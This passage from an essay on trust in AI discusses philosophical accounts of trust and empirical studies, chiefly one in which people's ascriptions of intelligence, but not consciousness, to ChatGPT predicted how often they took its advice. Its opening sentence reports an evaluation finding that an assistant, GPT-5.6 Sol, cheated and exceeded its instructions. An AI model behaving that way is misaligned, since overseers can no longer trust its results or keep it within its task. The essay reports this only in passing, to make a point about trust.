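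To find that an assistant exceeds its instructions is to predict its behavior and judge it against a standard, as METR did when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. This goes beyond prediction in the same way as finding that someone is bad at sums. But neither the prediction nor the standard concerns goodwill or commitment, so the case does not show that the assistant lacks some special quality, needed for trust, that a better one would have.

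The company, however, can make commitments. If it knew about the tests and released the assistant without mentioning them, its customers could complain that it had let them down. Holding back the release can be a way to avoid a commitment it may be unable to keep, as Hawley thinks trustworthy people do. But the delay is only modest evidence that the company is trustworthy, because companies can delay products for other reasons. Evidence from third parties would help.

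### What people ascribe and what they do

People speak of trusting AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which participants said that "I trust the AI" sounds natural but "I trust the moon" does not. Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may be a conceptual mistake, but think psychologists need the notion to understand how people behave.

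One review separates three things that researchers often confuse: judging a system trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. People can say they trust a system they never use, and they can also rely on one they say they don't trust. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

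Everett and colleagues also distinguish *performance trust*, which is trust that a system works well, from *moral trust*, which is trust that it is ethical and sincere. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they seem less moral. Moral trust in this sense requires only that people *treat* the system as a moral agent, so it can be common even if Ryan is right that such trust is always a mistake.

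Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who ascribe more of a mind to ChatGPT also follow its advice more. They recruited 500 adults in the United States in July and August 2024 and analysed results from 410, excluding most of the others for failing attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

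Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and 20 other mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ten of the 20 concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. About half the participants gave their ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards.

| What participants ascribed to ChatGPT | Average rating out of 100 | Those who ascribed more of it |
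|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59 | Took advice more often |
| Experience | 12 | Took advice slightly less often |
| Consciousness | 22 | Did not take advice more often |

Ratings of consciousness varied widely around the average, and 43 per cent of participants gave the lowest possible rating. The correlation between ascribing consciousness and taking advice was close to zero (−0.10). Colombatto and colleagues calculated that the results were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. By contrast, the results were more than 600 times more probable under statistical models that included intelligence ratings than under models that left them out.

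Participants who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not follow its advice more. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure what people do as well as what they say.

These results suggest that people deciding whether to take factual advice care about something close to competence, not about whether the adviser has feelings. The study can't show that ascribing intelligence *causes* people to take advice, because it only compared people who already had different opinions. Colombatto and colleagues also point out that feelings may matter more when the advice is about a relationship than about the population of Colombia.

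The evidence is mixed on whether the way a model is presented affects the mental capacities people ascribe to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people ascribed the same capacities to language models whether a news story compared the models to people or to computers. His participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking but below both for experience.

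### Beliefs and desires without rationality

To study whether people take the intentional stance toward robots, researchers often show people pictures of a robot and ask them to choose between a description that mentions its mental states and one that does not. They count those who choose the first as having taken the stance. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) argues that ascribing mental states is only half of the stance. For Dennett, someone who predicts behavior this way also assumes that the thing will act rationally on its beliefs and desires, and the questionnaires do not measure whether people assume this.

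Datteri's example is a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. Its owner thinks that it wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. She remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, so she goes to move the bin. Ascribing the belief and the desire would not have led her to do this unless she also expected the robot to act sensibly on them.

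A person can make either of the two assumptions without the other. A pedestrian may think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting him but step back from the kerb because he suspects that it sometimes acts irrationally. An engineer may assume that a thermostat does whatever best keeps a room at 20 degrees, without supposing that it wants anything.

If Datteri is right, many published results are weaker evidence about reliance than they appear to be. Two pedestrians who give the same answers on a questionnaire may behave differently at a crossing. Colombatto and colleagues' study is less open to this criticism, because it measured what people did with the advice, and several of the capacities it covered, such as planning and reasoning, come close to rationality. Still, someone can think a system can reason without expecting it to act on its reasons. And the pedestrian may not need to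 think about the car's rationality if he has seen a hundred such cars stop in time.

### What people are entitled to do

None of these experiments shows whether people are right to rely on AI systems. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness for this reason. Designers who make a system safe still can't program people's opinion of it, which may depend on features that have nothing to do with safety.

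Durán and Pozzi describe two ways of justifying reliance on a system. Engineers can try to make its workings *transparent*, often by using a second program to explain the first. But the second program may also be wrong, and checking it with a third raises the same problem. The other way is *computational reliabilism*, which bases reliance on testing, sound methods and scrutiny by other scientists, without examining the system's inner workings. A medical program could meet all these standards and still tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy. It is then unclear whether her doctor may keep relying on it or has to reconsider.

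Even an excellent prediction does not justify every action based on it. Durán and Pozzi mention a program that reportedly identified criminals from their faces with 95 per cent accuracy. A judge who sentenced a man because of the curve of his mouth would violate his right to a fair trial, even if she had no reason to doubt the program's prediction.

People may also be justified in trusting someone who does not deserve it. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients had ordinary reasons to trust her and no way of knowing that her credentials were false. Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses of justified trust: trust that is reasonable given what you know, and trust in someone who merits it. They think the second is what ultimately matters, but that users have to go by the first.

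Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position. The advice disagreed with them on 39 per cent of questions, and they switched to the advised answer on 58 per cent of those, so they changed about nine of their 40 answers. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent, so they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones almost as often as the reverse. This is unsurprising because the advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, about as often as they were. When two equally accurate people disagree about a question with two possible answers, and they make their mistakes independently, they are equally likely to be right.

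Yet it was not foolish of them to change their minds. They thought the advice came from ChatGPT, which was trained on an enormous amount of text and might well give the correct population of Colombia. If one of them later found out where the advice had really come from, she might feel let down, even though ChatGPT had never advised her.
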